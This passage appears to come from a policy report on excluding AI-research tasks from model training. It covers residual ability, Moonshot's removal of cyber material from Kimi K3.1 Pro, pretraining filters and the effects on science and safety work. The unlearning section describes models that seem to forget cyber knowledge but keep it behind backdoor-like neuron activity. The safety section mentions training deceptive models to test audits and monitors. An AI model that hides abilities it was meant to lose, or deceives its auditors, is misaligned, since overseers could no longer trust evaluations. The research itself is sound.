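AI researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. This skill might depend more on the excluded tasks than coding does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures it separately from coding. The model under test receives a research problem, for instance in selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model, and describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The first model then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total.

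Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight problems, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. They score a model by how much GPU time it saves. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, its multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, regardless of GPU time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good answer. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give fast feedback and are easy to check. Their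 test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, where feedback may take months.

These results show that current models are good at choosing experiments, but not how they became good at it. Their training may have included the research practice that a narrow rule would exclude. Model size also seems to matter. *rTaste* (2026) describes a test in which agents read a new paper, propose five inexpensive experiments, predict the outcomes and rank the proposals. On average, about three in five proposals from the four larger models met the study's standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. Having a model work as a team of researchers did not measurably improve its proposals.

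A model can also learn to judge experiments without running them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes fine-tuning 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two ideas would score better on a benchmark, given a research goal and a description of each idea. Even the broad rule would permit this task.

Records of old experiments are another source of judgement. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments in pretraining, post-training and the running of finished models, which together used over 171,000 GPU-hours. Lessons from these records helped language models rank new experiments in the same research setting, raising the rank correlation with the true outcomes by 0.27 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the benefit carried over to other settings. When research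 agents used the predictions to decide what to try, the best improvement they found grew by 15.8% with lessons from the same setting and 11.6% with lessons from other settings. Adding such lessons could help more than switching to a different language model.

The excluded tasks would also let a model choose an experiment, run it and learn from the outcome. This practice takes a lot of compute. At 40 GPU-hours an attempt, the roughly 13,800 attempts in the coding study by Mehta and colleagues would take about 550,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the amount used for those 2,600 records. A leading AI company could probably supply that much, so the narrow rule might deprive it of some useful training. But the company could still train on its records of past experiments.

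### Notes and tools at run time

An agent can also improve by reading notes, which none of the three rules covers. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes down what worked and what failed after each Kaggle contest. The system sorts the notes into general advice, advice for one type of data, and advice for one contest, and loads only the relevant ones. According to one general note, combining a strong predictor with a weaker one can lower the score.

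On the same 22 contests that Du and colleagues used, the system won medals in 40.9% without notes and in 77.3% with general notes and notes on the relevant type of data. This 36-point increase is about as large as the one Du and colleagues got by training a different model, and it required no change to the weights.

This comparison favors the notes, however, because Kim and colleagues repeated only the 13 contests that the system had failed and kept the nine medals it had already won. Some of the eight new medals may reflect the second try rather than the notes. In a more controlled test on eight contests, the system won eight medals with sorted notes, five with no notes, and five with all 159 notes loaded at once. But the three-medal difference is weak evidence, because the sorted notes in this test included advice from the system's earlier work on particular contests, and Kim and colleagues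 ran each version only once.

The program that organises a model's work can also change its performance a great deal, as *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports for one model. The paper argues that such programs alone do not produce a robust skill that carries over to other settings, and that developers need RL for that.

Notes can supply some of the field knowledge that permitted training may not, such as which methods suit which data. If Mehta and colleagues are right, ordinary coding tasks teach a model to check its work and finish the job, but add little knowledge of any particular field. All three rules allow developers to use machine learning contests as tests, so a developer could collect notes during those tests. Nobody seems to have tried combining notes with permitted training on a model without machine learning practice, but it is an obvious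 way to recover some of the ability that an exclusion removes.

### Estimating the residual without an ablation

The evidence suggests that a narrow rule would leave much of the AI research ability gained from training. A developer could still train on machine learning contests, GPU kernels and data loaders. Training that included such contests raised one model's medal count from about eight to 16, out of a possible 22, and training on a wide range of research topics helped agents tune a small language model. It would be surprising if less than half of the gain in AI research ability remained, though no experiment has measured the share.

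The middle rule is harder to assess because it would also remove most of the contests. The 77% that Xie and colleagues' results imply for bug fixing suggests that neighbouring tasks can replace much of the missing practice. Du and colleagues' results suggest that they cannot replace all of it, because their starting model could already code and use tools, yet further training, much of it on machine learning, nearly doubled its medals.

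A proper ablation would train two copies of one model, one with the excluded tasks and one without. The second copy would need an equal amount of permitted practice instead, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the missing subject with the effect of less training. The researchers would then give both copies the same notes and tools and test them on work the rule is meant to limit, such as the RE-Bench environments, and on choosing experiments. They would have to repeat the training several times, since a handful of tasks can swing scores on these benchmarks.

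An outside group could run a modest version of the ablation, since Mehta and colleagues trained a very large open model on 64 GPUs. It is less clear whether the result would hold for the strongest models, because the evidence on model size conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in the subjects they practised than in others, which would lower the residual ability in frontier models. But Cai and colleagues found that the largest model gained the most on MLAgentBench, which differs from the training tasks. Until someone runs the ablation, the closest real cases are developers removing other material from training, as Moonshot did with cyberattack tasks.

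## What happened when developers removed material from training

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. Because anyone can download published weights and the company can't recall them, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training. It also tested a version trained with that material. The comparison is close to the ablation that rule-makers lack for AI research, but it covers hacking instead.

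### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without cyber training

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of subject areas. As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data (general material used between pretraining and RL) and to a set of security tasks in the RL mix. The tasks had ended up there as a by-product of collecting general training material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A developer that wants to exclude a class of tasks may first have to find out how many of those tasks it already uses.

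Moonshot removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested models trained with and without that material on its own test of exploit writing, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. For each task, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5%, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

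Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro gives much better evidence about the removal than comparing either version with K3. K3.1 Pro also had far more training than K3, and Moonshot replaced some of its attention layers (the parts that relate each word to the others), according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

Even the closer comparison leaves some doubt. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the unfiltered model only as "a similar version", and Maier notes that the announcement gives no details of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how many tasks Moonshot removed or whether it replaced them. If it didn't, part of the gap may come from less training overall. Outsiders also don't know how Moonshot decided which tasks to remove. Finding a memory error in a C program, for example, could count as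 security research or as ordinary debugging.

### How much of the gain survived

The formula for residual ability applies directly, with K3's score as the starting point:

residual ability = (81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

By this measure, the removal took away only about a sixth of what the model would have gained. But it also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of the tasks for the unfiltered version to 19.0% for the released one. Both descriptions are accurate, and they sound so different because the scores are near the top of the scale, where a few percentage points make a large difference to the number of failures.

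Statisticians often deal with this by using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. Another option is to count how many times the failure rate has halved since K3. The estimate of residual ability depends on the choice:

| Scale | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro without the removal | K3.1 Pro as released | Residual ability |
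|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.0% | 83% |
| Log-odds of success | −0.69 | 2.25 | 1.45 | 73% |
| Halvings of the failure rate since K3 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 64% |

The right scale depends on how people would use the ability. Suppose an attack needs five exploits in a row, and one failure ends it. If the chances are independent, the unfiltered model completes the attack 61% of the time (0.905⁵), the released model 35% and K3 less than 1%, so residual ability is 57%. If the attacker instead needs one exploit and can go through the whole process twice, the success rates are 99% for the unfiltered model, 96% for the released one and 56% for K3, so residual ability is 94%. Real chances are not independent, since a model that has failed at a task three times may well lack something it would also need on a fourth attempt, but the direction of the effect should still hold.

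Much of AI research is closer to the second case, because a failed experiment usually uses some computing time and the agent can then run another. A long training run that nobody can afford to repeat is closer to the first. Rule-makers would do well to choose the scale before seeing any results, because a developer could otherwise pick the scale that best supports its argument.

The test also appears to be small. Moonshot's score table gives 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 57.1% for another open model, GLM-5.3. These and the three Kimi scores match 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the removal than without it. One more failure by the released model would have put residual ability at 75% on the simple scale, and one more success at 92%. Chance could easily produce a gap of two tasks, so the result is weak evidence that the removal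 had any effect, but better evidence that the effect was not very large.

Two tasks were still enough to change K3.1 Pro's rank on this test. It scored just below DeepSeek's open model but would have scored above it without the removal. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability.

### General coding and outside tests

Moonshot wanted to reduce hacking ability without harming ordinary programming, but the reported scores don't show whether the removal harmed programming. The released model, K3.1 Pro, programs better than its predecessor, K3. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The reported scores for the unfiltered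 version cover only exploit writing, so the removal could have reduced coding ability somewhat, with gains from extra training hiding the loss.

A comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 provides indirect evidence of the removal's effect. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro is less than a point behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but 16 points behind on ExploitBench and 14 behind on ExploitGym, two tests of exploit writing. These gaps are consistent with the removal having weakened the model's hacking but not its coding. However, K3.1 Pro is also 25 points behind on a set of scientific command-line tasks and 33 behind on Program Bench, a coding test. Moonshot reported no removal in those areas, so the weaker exploit scores may have nothing to do with the missing data.

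Scores on outside tests of hacking also rose steeply. On Artificial Analysis's version of CyberGym, K3 scored 58% and the released K3.1 Pro scored 95%, slightly above a rival cyber model called Daybreak Blue. On its broader Cyber Index, the score rose from 41% to 64%. Whatever effect the removal had, Moonshot still released a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. A developer that excluded machine learning tasks while expanding the rest of its RL could likewise see AI research ability grow from one model to the next, only somewhat more slowly.

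### Filtering before pretraining

Moonshot began removing security material only after K3 could already carry out cyberattacks. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Removing the material from the later stages of training could limit what K3.1 Pro learned beyond K3's existing abilities, but could not remove those abilities.

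For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, the filter combined lists of suspicious keywords with a classifier trained to recognise high-risk text, and removed 8–9% of the dataset. The researchers compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones and with models that had received safety training after pretraining.

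The filtered models did as well as the others on standard tests, including commonsense reasoning and scientific questions. It was also hard to teach them the missing material. To simulate an attack, the researchers trained them on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology, bioweapons and the engineering of viruses. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, on more than 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). By the researchers' measure, filtering was over ten times more effective than the best earlier methods.

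This is a far better result than Moonshot's, but the filter may have weakened the model in ways the standard tests didn't detect. Texts about biological weapons surely make up much less than 8% of any general dataset, so the filter probably removed a lot of harmless biology. A general test contains few questions on the specialised topics where performance would drop most.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or the model found it with a search tool. Filtering kept the knowledge out of the model's weights but didn't remove its ability to read and apply such information.

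Developers could instead train on everything and then try to make the model forget the dangerous part, which is called unlearning. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning for cyberattack knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models appeared to have forgotten it, because their accuracy on 1,987 multiple-choice questions fell towards the level of guessing while their general performance held up.

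Shone and Dunlap then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. The unlearning methods with the best test scores worked somewhat like a backdoor. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active when the model processed text about cybersecurity, which added noise that disrupted the answer without erasing the knowledge. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing.

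The study shows that a low score is poor evidence that an ability is gone, though it did not test whether these models could help anyone carry out an attack. A developer that trained a model on machine learning tasks and later claimed to have removed the skill would need more evidence than a low benchmark score. Shone and Dunlap suggest that, from the start of training, developers keep dangerous information separate.

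### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

*Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot's test probably had different results partly because they concern different kinds of ability. A model learns an obscure fact about a virus mainly from text that states it. If 100 documents contain the fact and a filter catches 99, the model sees it once and may be unable to work it out from the rest of its training text. But many tasks teach a skill such as finding out why a program crashes. If 10,000 training tasks use that skill and a rule removes 1,000, the model still practises it 9,000 times.

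To write an exploit for the Linux kernel, an agent needs to know how the kernel protects its memory, but it also has to read unfamiliar code, guess where the fault is, test the guess and try again. General coding tasks teach these general skills, and Moonshot kept those tasks in training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) raises the same difficulty about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Even harmless coding outputs may teach skills useful in cyberattacks.

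The two cases differ in other ways, so they can't prove this explanation. The Oxford team filtered all the pretraining data and tested mainly for knowledge, whereas Moonshot filtered only the later stages and tested what an agent could do. Filtering early may matter as much as filtering facts rather than skills. A cleaner experiment would remove a set of facts and a skill from the same model's training data at the same stage, then compare how much of each the model lost.

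AI research ability is probably mostly a matter of skill. Much of the work is writing code, finding faults and running fair comparisons, and the transfer experiments suggest that models can learn a good part of this from neighbouring tasks. Machine learning is also a larger and more ordinary part of programming than exploit writing, so permitted tasks would overlap with it more. Moonshot removed text as well as tasks, while all three candidate rules leave the textbooks and papers in place. These differences give some reason to expect that a narrow rule would leave at least as much of the gain as Moonshot's removal did. The main reason for doubt is that AI research involves long projects and difficult judgements, which a test of single exploits doesn't measure.

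Some of what AI researchers know resembles rare facts. Leading companies have unpublished knowledge about which data mixtures work best and how very large training runs go wrong, which an agent is unlikely to learn by fixing bugs in a web application. Keeping such material out of training might limit a model more than removing a thousand Kaggle contests. But the companies that have this knowledge are also the ones whose use of AI in research causes the most concern, and their staff could give it to the agent when it starts work.

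Moonshot's score table already includes PostTrain Bench, which tests how well agents post-train language models. K3.1 Pro scored 36.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.8. A developer that ran the missing ablation could publish scores on a test like this for the models trained with and without the material, much as Moonshot did for exploits.

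## What a broad rule costs in data science, scientific computing and systems work

AI researchers share most of their tools and many of their methods with people in other fields. This overlap lets a model keep much of its AI research ability under a narrow rule. It also gives a broad rule a large forfeited value, which is the useful ability outside AI research that a model lacks because of the exclusion. For example, a model trained under the broad rule would still have been trained on statistics textbooks and could still try to fit a regression for a customer. The forfeited value is the difference between how well it does this and how well it would have done with practice, which is less than the total value of the work.

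### Data science

Data scientists fit a model to one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, because a model can score well on familiar data by memorising it. Keeping the two parts separate can be difficult. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans from 2,000 patients, and an agent assigns each scan to a part at random. Most patients will then have scans in both parts, so a network can score well by matching a patient's anatomy instead of detecting the disease. Statisticians call this leakage. Splitting the data by patient solves the problem, but the agent has to notice it first. The faulty program runs without errors and reports a better score than the correct one.

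Machine learning contests can teach an agent to notice a leaky split, such as one that puts the same patient's records in both the training and validation sets, because the grader holds its own test data. If the organisers have kept the test patients out of the data they release, an agent that relies on a leaky split will tend to choose the wrong model and earn a lower reward. Ordinary coding tasks rarely penalise this mistake, since their tests mostly check whether a program does what the instructions ask.

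Many users would not catch the mistake either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, each describing one task for which they had used AI. The five most common uses were data handling, statistical analysis, visualisation, debugging and scientific computing. Over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, which would not reveal the leak in the hospital program, but few mentioned automated tests or a review by another person.

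The middle rule would divide data science by method. An agent could practise predicting taxi fares or loan defaults with decision trees, but not finding tumours in scans with neural networks, so hospitals would lose more than banks. The broad rule would remove both kinds of practice, as well as the regression on clinical-trial results. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports that Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses an agent as coding support for research on the genetics of brain cancer. The broad rule would also affect people like him, because analyses of large genetic datasets usually involve fitting statistical models.

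### Scientific computing

Much of scientific computing involves no fitted model. Engineers and climate scientists simulate physical systems by dividing space and time into small steps and solving equations at each one. They check a solver by changing the step size. If the error is proportional to the square of the step size, halving the step should cut the error to about a quarter, and any other result suggests a fault. Agents can learn such checks by practising on solvers. The middle rule allows this practice, but the broad rule excludes it whenever the solver runs on a GPU, as many of the largest simulations do.

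Scientists already use agents for this kind of work. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a September event where researchers discussed agents that write, run and revise code to improve climate models. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, which computed 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, 15 of them for the first time, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. Schwartz reports that the toolkit led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. Even the broad rule would allow practice on integrals like these, as long as the agent used ordinary processors.

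*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight projects in which scientists used coding agents to repair, speed up or replace research software. The scientists were using agents rather than training them, but a developer could turn similar work into training tasks. The table shows which of those tasks the middle and broad rules would exclude; the narrow rule would allow all eight.

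| Project | What the agents did | Reported result | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Moved a neural network for immunology to a newer machine learning library | Predictions agreed within small tolerances | Probably | Yes |
| HelixForge | Rewrote for GPUs a program that inserts known mutations into DNA data | 59.6 times faster | No | Yes |
| bayesm | Rewrote a set of statistical models in a faster language | Faster, with results within preset tolerances | No | Yes |
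| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools for RNA data | More than 60 times faster | No | No |
| rustar-aligner | Replaced an abandoned program that matches RNA data to a genome | Over 99.8% agreement with the original | No | No |
| hifiasm | Sped up a program that assembles genomes | 14.7% less time on human data | No | No |
| HI.SIM | Sped up a simulator of DNA sequencing | 31% less time, identical output | No | No |
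| cyvcf2 | Modernised the packaging of a genetics library | Updated build and release process | No | No |

The middle rule probably covers MHCflurry because the agent has to run the network to check that it still works. The five projects that every rule allows include RustQC, which has the largest estimated benefit. Li and colleagues calculate that using it on all the RNA data submitted to a European archive in a year would save between 1.2 and 3.7 million processor-hours. The table shows that a lot of valuable work needs neither machine learning nor a GPU. It can't show what proportion of scientific computing a rule would affect, because the contributors chose their own projects, mostly in genetics. They also measured their own results, and several of the report's authors work at OpenAI, which sells one of the agents.

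The loss is greater where scientists replace equations with trained networks. To forecast hurricanes this way, a researcher chooses the inputs, trains a network on past storms, tests it on later seasons and looks for the conditions in which it fails. This work is both meteorology and machine learning engineering, so a rule cannot exclude one without the other, and the same is true of predicting protein structures. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, collected data on more than 2,600 specialised AI models in fields from materials science to weather forecasting, and found that the scientists they surveyed use such models about as much as they use coding assistants. People could still build these models under either the middle or the broad rule, but their agents would help them less.

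### Systems work

Systems engineers make computers run programs quickly and reliably. They write kernels, improve the compilers that translate source code into a chip's instructions, design schedulers that assign jobs to machines, and maintain storage. An agent trained on these tasks learns to find where a program spends its time, move data less often, and keep thousands of processors busy without letting them corrupt each other's results.

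An improvement often helps both AI companies and other users of computing. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which are also used to model bridges and molecules. Suppose an agent changes a GPU compiler so that programs read memory in a better order, which cuts the time needed to train a network and to run a weather simulation by 10% each. The middle rule would exclude the task if its grader timed the training and allow it if the grader timed the simulation, although the agent would learn nearly the same thing in both cases.

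The middle rule removes practice on the neural-network kernel and the data loader. That practice would benefit AI companies most directly, but also hospitals and translation services that run their own networks. The broad rule also removes both bug fixes and nearly everything that runs on a GPU. The ban on GPU work could exclude useful projects like HelixForge, whose output geneticists use to test software that looks for mutations. Its GPU version runs faster and cut the average error in mutation frequency from 0.076 to 0.034.

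Agents are still weak at some systems work, so current use may understate the loss from a broad rule. Besides their low success rate on code for running finished models, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A model that fails most of the time has more to gain from practice than one that nearly always succeeds. But these rates are an imperfect measure of ability, because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved.

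### Safety research

AI safety researchers also train, tune and test neural networks. Interpretability researchers train probes, and alignment researchers may train a small model to deceive its users, then test whether an auditing method detects the deception. Others build monitors to detect dangerous actions by agents, and measure how many the monitors miss. The middle rule would stop agents from practising almost all of this work.

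The narrow rule would affect safety research less, though its effects would be odd. It would exclude practice at making a chatbot more honest but allow the experiment with the deceptive model, because that experiment doesn't produce a better model.

How much this matters depends on whether the exclusion slows safety research more than it slows the research that makes models more capable. Suppose a company needs 36 units of capability research to reach a milestone, and agents trained without the exclusion let its capability and safety teams each complete 3 units a month. The company reaches the milestone in 12 months, with 36 units of safety research done. If the exclusion slows both teams to 2 units a month, the milestone takes 18 months and the safety team still completes 36 units. If capability research slows to 2 units a month but safety research slows to 1.5, the safety team completes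 only 27 units in those 18 months. If safety research slows only to 2.5, it completes 45.

There is little evidence about which of these cases is realistic. In the same news report, OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models, though AI models had helped carry them out. Some pretraining researchers had worked out solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said important ideas had come from it. This hints that pretraining research, which is mostly about capability, relies on agents slightly more. But an exclusion would probably make agents worse at running experiments more than at choosing ideas, and all of these groups use agents to run experiments.

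### How large the loss could be

Surveys and usage records show that technical workers are among the heaviest users of AI. In Anthropic's June report on how people use Claude (2026), computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of survey respondents and about the same share of Claude use, compared with 4% of US employment. According to Census Bureau figures reported in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, 55% of US workers use AI on the job. The bureau's list of uses puts data analysis or visualisation at 21% and writing code lower.

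OpenAI (2026) counted about 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from 1.3 million users. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, nearly half of whom use AI every day. They said AI saves them almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

These figures cover every use of AI, and even the broad rule would leave most of that use unaffected. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) likewise reports that scientists and engineers use ChatGPT mostly for writing and least for analysis and calculations. Eisty's respondents named more technical uses because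 the survey asked people who write code about their programming.

A rough formula separates the part that a rule puts at risk:

hours lost = hours saved by AI × share of those hours from excluded kinds of task × proportion of that saving lost without practice

Suppose excluded kinds of task account for 20% of the seven hours, and a model that wasn't trained on them saves a quarter less time on them. The loss is 7 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes, a week. If the figures are 40% and one half, the loss is 1.4 hours a week. Nobody has measured either figure, so a rule-maker can't work out from the survey whether the loss is closer to 21 minutes or to 1.4 hours.

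Message counts are a poor guide to technical work's share of AI use. Anthropic found that a conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. One request to build an app can therefore involve as much computation as 15 explanations. Anthropic also found that token use tends to rise with the wages of the associated occupation, so a count that treats all requests equally probably understates the value of technical work. Code and technical work make up about a sixth of what people produce with Claude in Anthropic's count, but that count leaves out Claude Code, the product that programmers use most.

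Averages also hide who would bear the loss. In a survey of 38,375 US adults, *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for more than half of all the hours saved. If one scientist in 20 builds models for a living, saves the average seven hours and loses half of that under the broad rule, the average saving for all scientists would fall by about ten minutes. A survey could easily miss that change, but each modeller would lose three and a half hours.

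Hours saved don't translate directly into discoveries either. Codreanu and colleagues found that as AI speeds up computation, experiments and checking become the bottleneck, and scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist whose laboratory is booked for months may lose little if an agent takes an extra day to fit a model, but a climate scientist who works entirely on computers would lose more. All these surveys also describe current models, whereas a rule would affect later ones, which people may use for work no agent can do today.

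### Whether transfer and specialised models could fill the gap

Defenders of a broad rule can reply that much of this ability would return by other routes. If permitted coding tasks can teach AI research, they should teach data science too. Where those tasks fall short, people could use specialised models, which predict protein structures or the weather but can't do general research. But the more skills transfer from permitted tasks, including to AI research, the less a broad rule achieves. The reply can still be partly right, because transfer may restore more ability in some fields than in others.

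In data science, a larger model can make up for some missing training. In the transparent conductors contest, two much larger models reached errors of 0.083 and 0.072 through prompting alone, the second after 100 hours of attempts, compared with the 0.059 that Yang and colleagues got by training a small model. In an essay-grading contest, prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.794 and the trained small model scored 0.746. However, Yang and colleagues could not know what the larger models had already been trained on. Software that automatically tries many models and keeps the best can handle routine predictions from tables. It can't account for two scans coming from the same patient unless someone supplies that information, so the skill users most need in an agent, noticing such links, is also the hardest to replace.

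The case for transfer is strongest for solvers. The coding agent that Mehta and colleagues trained found a way to test its equation solver without having practised on any. It also found ways to test its work in other unfamiliar areas. When asked to design hardware for a games console, it wrote a software emulator of the console and compared the two instruction by instruction. When asked for a program to decompress files, with no compressed files to test it on, it first wrote a compressor. These are selected successes, but they suggest that a model could still learn how to check a simulation if GPU solvers were excluded from its training. However, in seven of Li and colleagues' eight projects, people had to decide whether the work was correct, and the agents' own assessments were unreliable.

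Specialised models help most when somebody has already built the one a scientist needs. A biologist can get a protein structure from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, whether or not a general agent knows how to train networks, but a plant scientist with photographs of a newly discovered crop disease has no such model and needs help building one. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use language models for coding, general analysis and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data. Each kind makes the other more useful, so a weaker general agent might reduce what scientists get from specialised models instead of making them rely on those models more.

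A developer could instead train a specialised agent, for example one that only does data science. The broad rule as drafted forbids this, but a drafter could add an exception. A fairly small model trained for machine learning contests has won medals in them, which suggests that such an agent would work well. The agent would also be good at machine learning engineering, and the developer's own researchers could use it for that. With the exception, the rule would still protect against a feedback loop only if somebody outside the research teams controlled access to the agent.

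In systems work, even controlled access might not keep an agent's work from helping AI developers. Suppose a company lets outside customers, but not AI researchers, use its kernel-writing agent. If a customer publishes a faster matrix multiplication, every AI company can copy it the same day. Training on permitted work for ordinary processors would restore some of the skill lost to a broad rule, since projects such as HI.SIM teach an agent to avoid repeated calculations and needless copying. It would not teach the agent to coordinate thousands of GPU threads, a skill that owners of both simulations and language models would pay for.

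Substitutes for the excluded training tasks are weakest in safety research. An agent that can train a deceptive model and test an auditing method on it can run many other training experiments, so a specialised safety agent would have much of the ability that the rule is meant to limit. Ordinary coding practice would still help an agent write reliable experimental code. But safety researchers also need to judge whether a probe has found what a model represents or only a pattern in the test examples, and fixing bugs teaches an agent little about that.

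## Why developers would relabel environments, and how a rule can limit it

A developer that could lose useful training under the rule has a reason to describe its environments in ways that make them seem exempt. The developer also writes the descriptions, and many environments can be described accurately in several ways. If an agent learns to predict which patients will return to hospital, the developer could truthfully file the task under medicine, statistics, data science or machine learning. A rule might cover only tasks filed under machine learning.

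Relabelling means describing or reshaping a covered task so that it falls outside the rule. It can be hard to distinguish from honest doubt about where a task belongs. One engineer may file the hospital task under medicine because they don't know where the rule puts it. Another may suspect that a reviewer would call it machine learning, but choose "medicine" to keep it in training. Both write the same true label, so a reviewer can't tell from the label alone which of them acted in good faith. A developer can also redesign the task, changing the feature that the rule mentions while keeping most of the practice the task provides. The new label is then accurate, and the developer may not have broken the rule.

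Guidance helps engineers who are unsure how to label an environment, but it also shows determined developers exactly what the rule excludes. Penalties can discourage people from choosing a convenient label. They do little to stop developers from redesigning tasks to avoid the rule, unless it also covers tasks that teach the same skill as an excluded one.

### When relabelling pays

A developer can compare what it gains by keeping a task with what it expects to lose. Let V be the value of keeping the task, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Relabelling pays when

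V > p × F

Suppose the task is worth $200,000 and the penalty is $2 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is $100,000, and the developer gains an average of $100,000 by relabelling. At 10%, the expected penalty equals the value of the task, so the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter relabelling. If a developer that is caught also loses the value of the task, the threshold falls to 200,000 / 2,200,000, or about 9%.

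A p of 10% is harder to reach than it may sound, because p is the chance that the developer actually pays. Suppose auditors examine half of all environments, recognise the problem in half of the relabelled ones they see, and can prove intent in 40% of those cases. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. Intent is harder to prove when a task can be accurately described in more ways.

V also depends on what else the developer may train on. If the best permitted replacement for the $200,000 task is worth $150,000, the developer gains only $50,000 by relabelling, and a 2.5% chance of detection removes the incentive. If the best replacement is worth $20,000, the chance of detection has to be 9%.

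The formula leaves out reputation and the many people who follow rules they could safely break, so it may predict too much relabelling. It also leaves out competition, and a developer that thinks its rivals are relabelling may value a task well above its price.

### What environments cost and who builds them

For Epoch AI's FAQ on RL environments, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment sellers and AI companies. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that copies of ordinary websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The $200,000 in the example could therefore buy one elaborate environment or a hundred tasks at $2,000 each.

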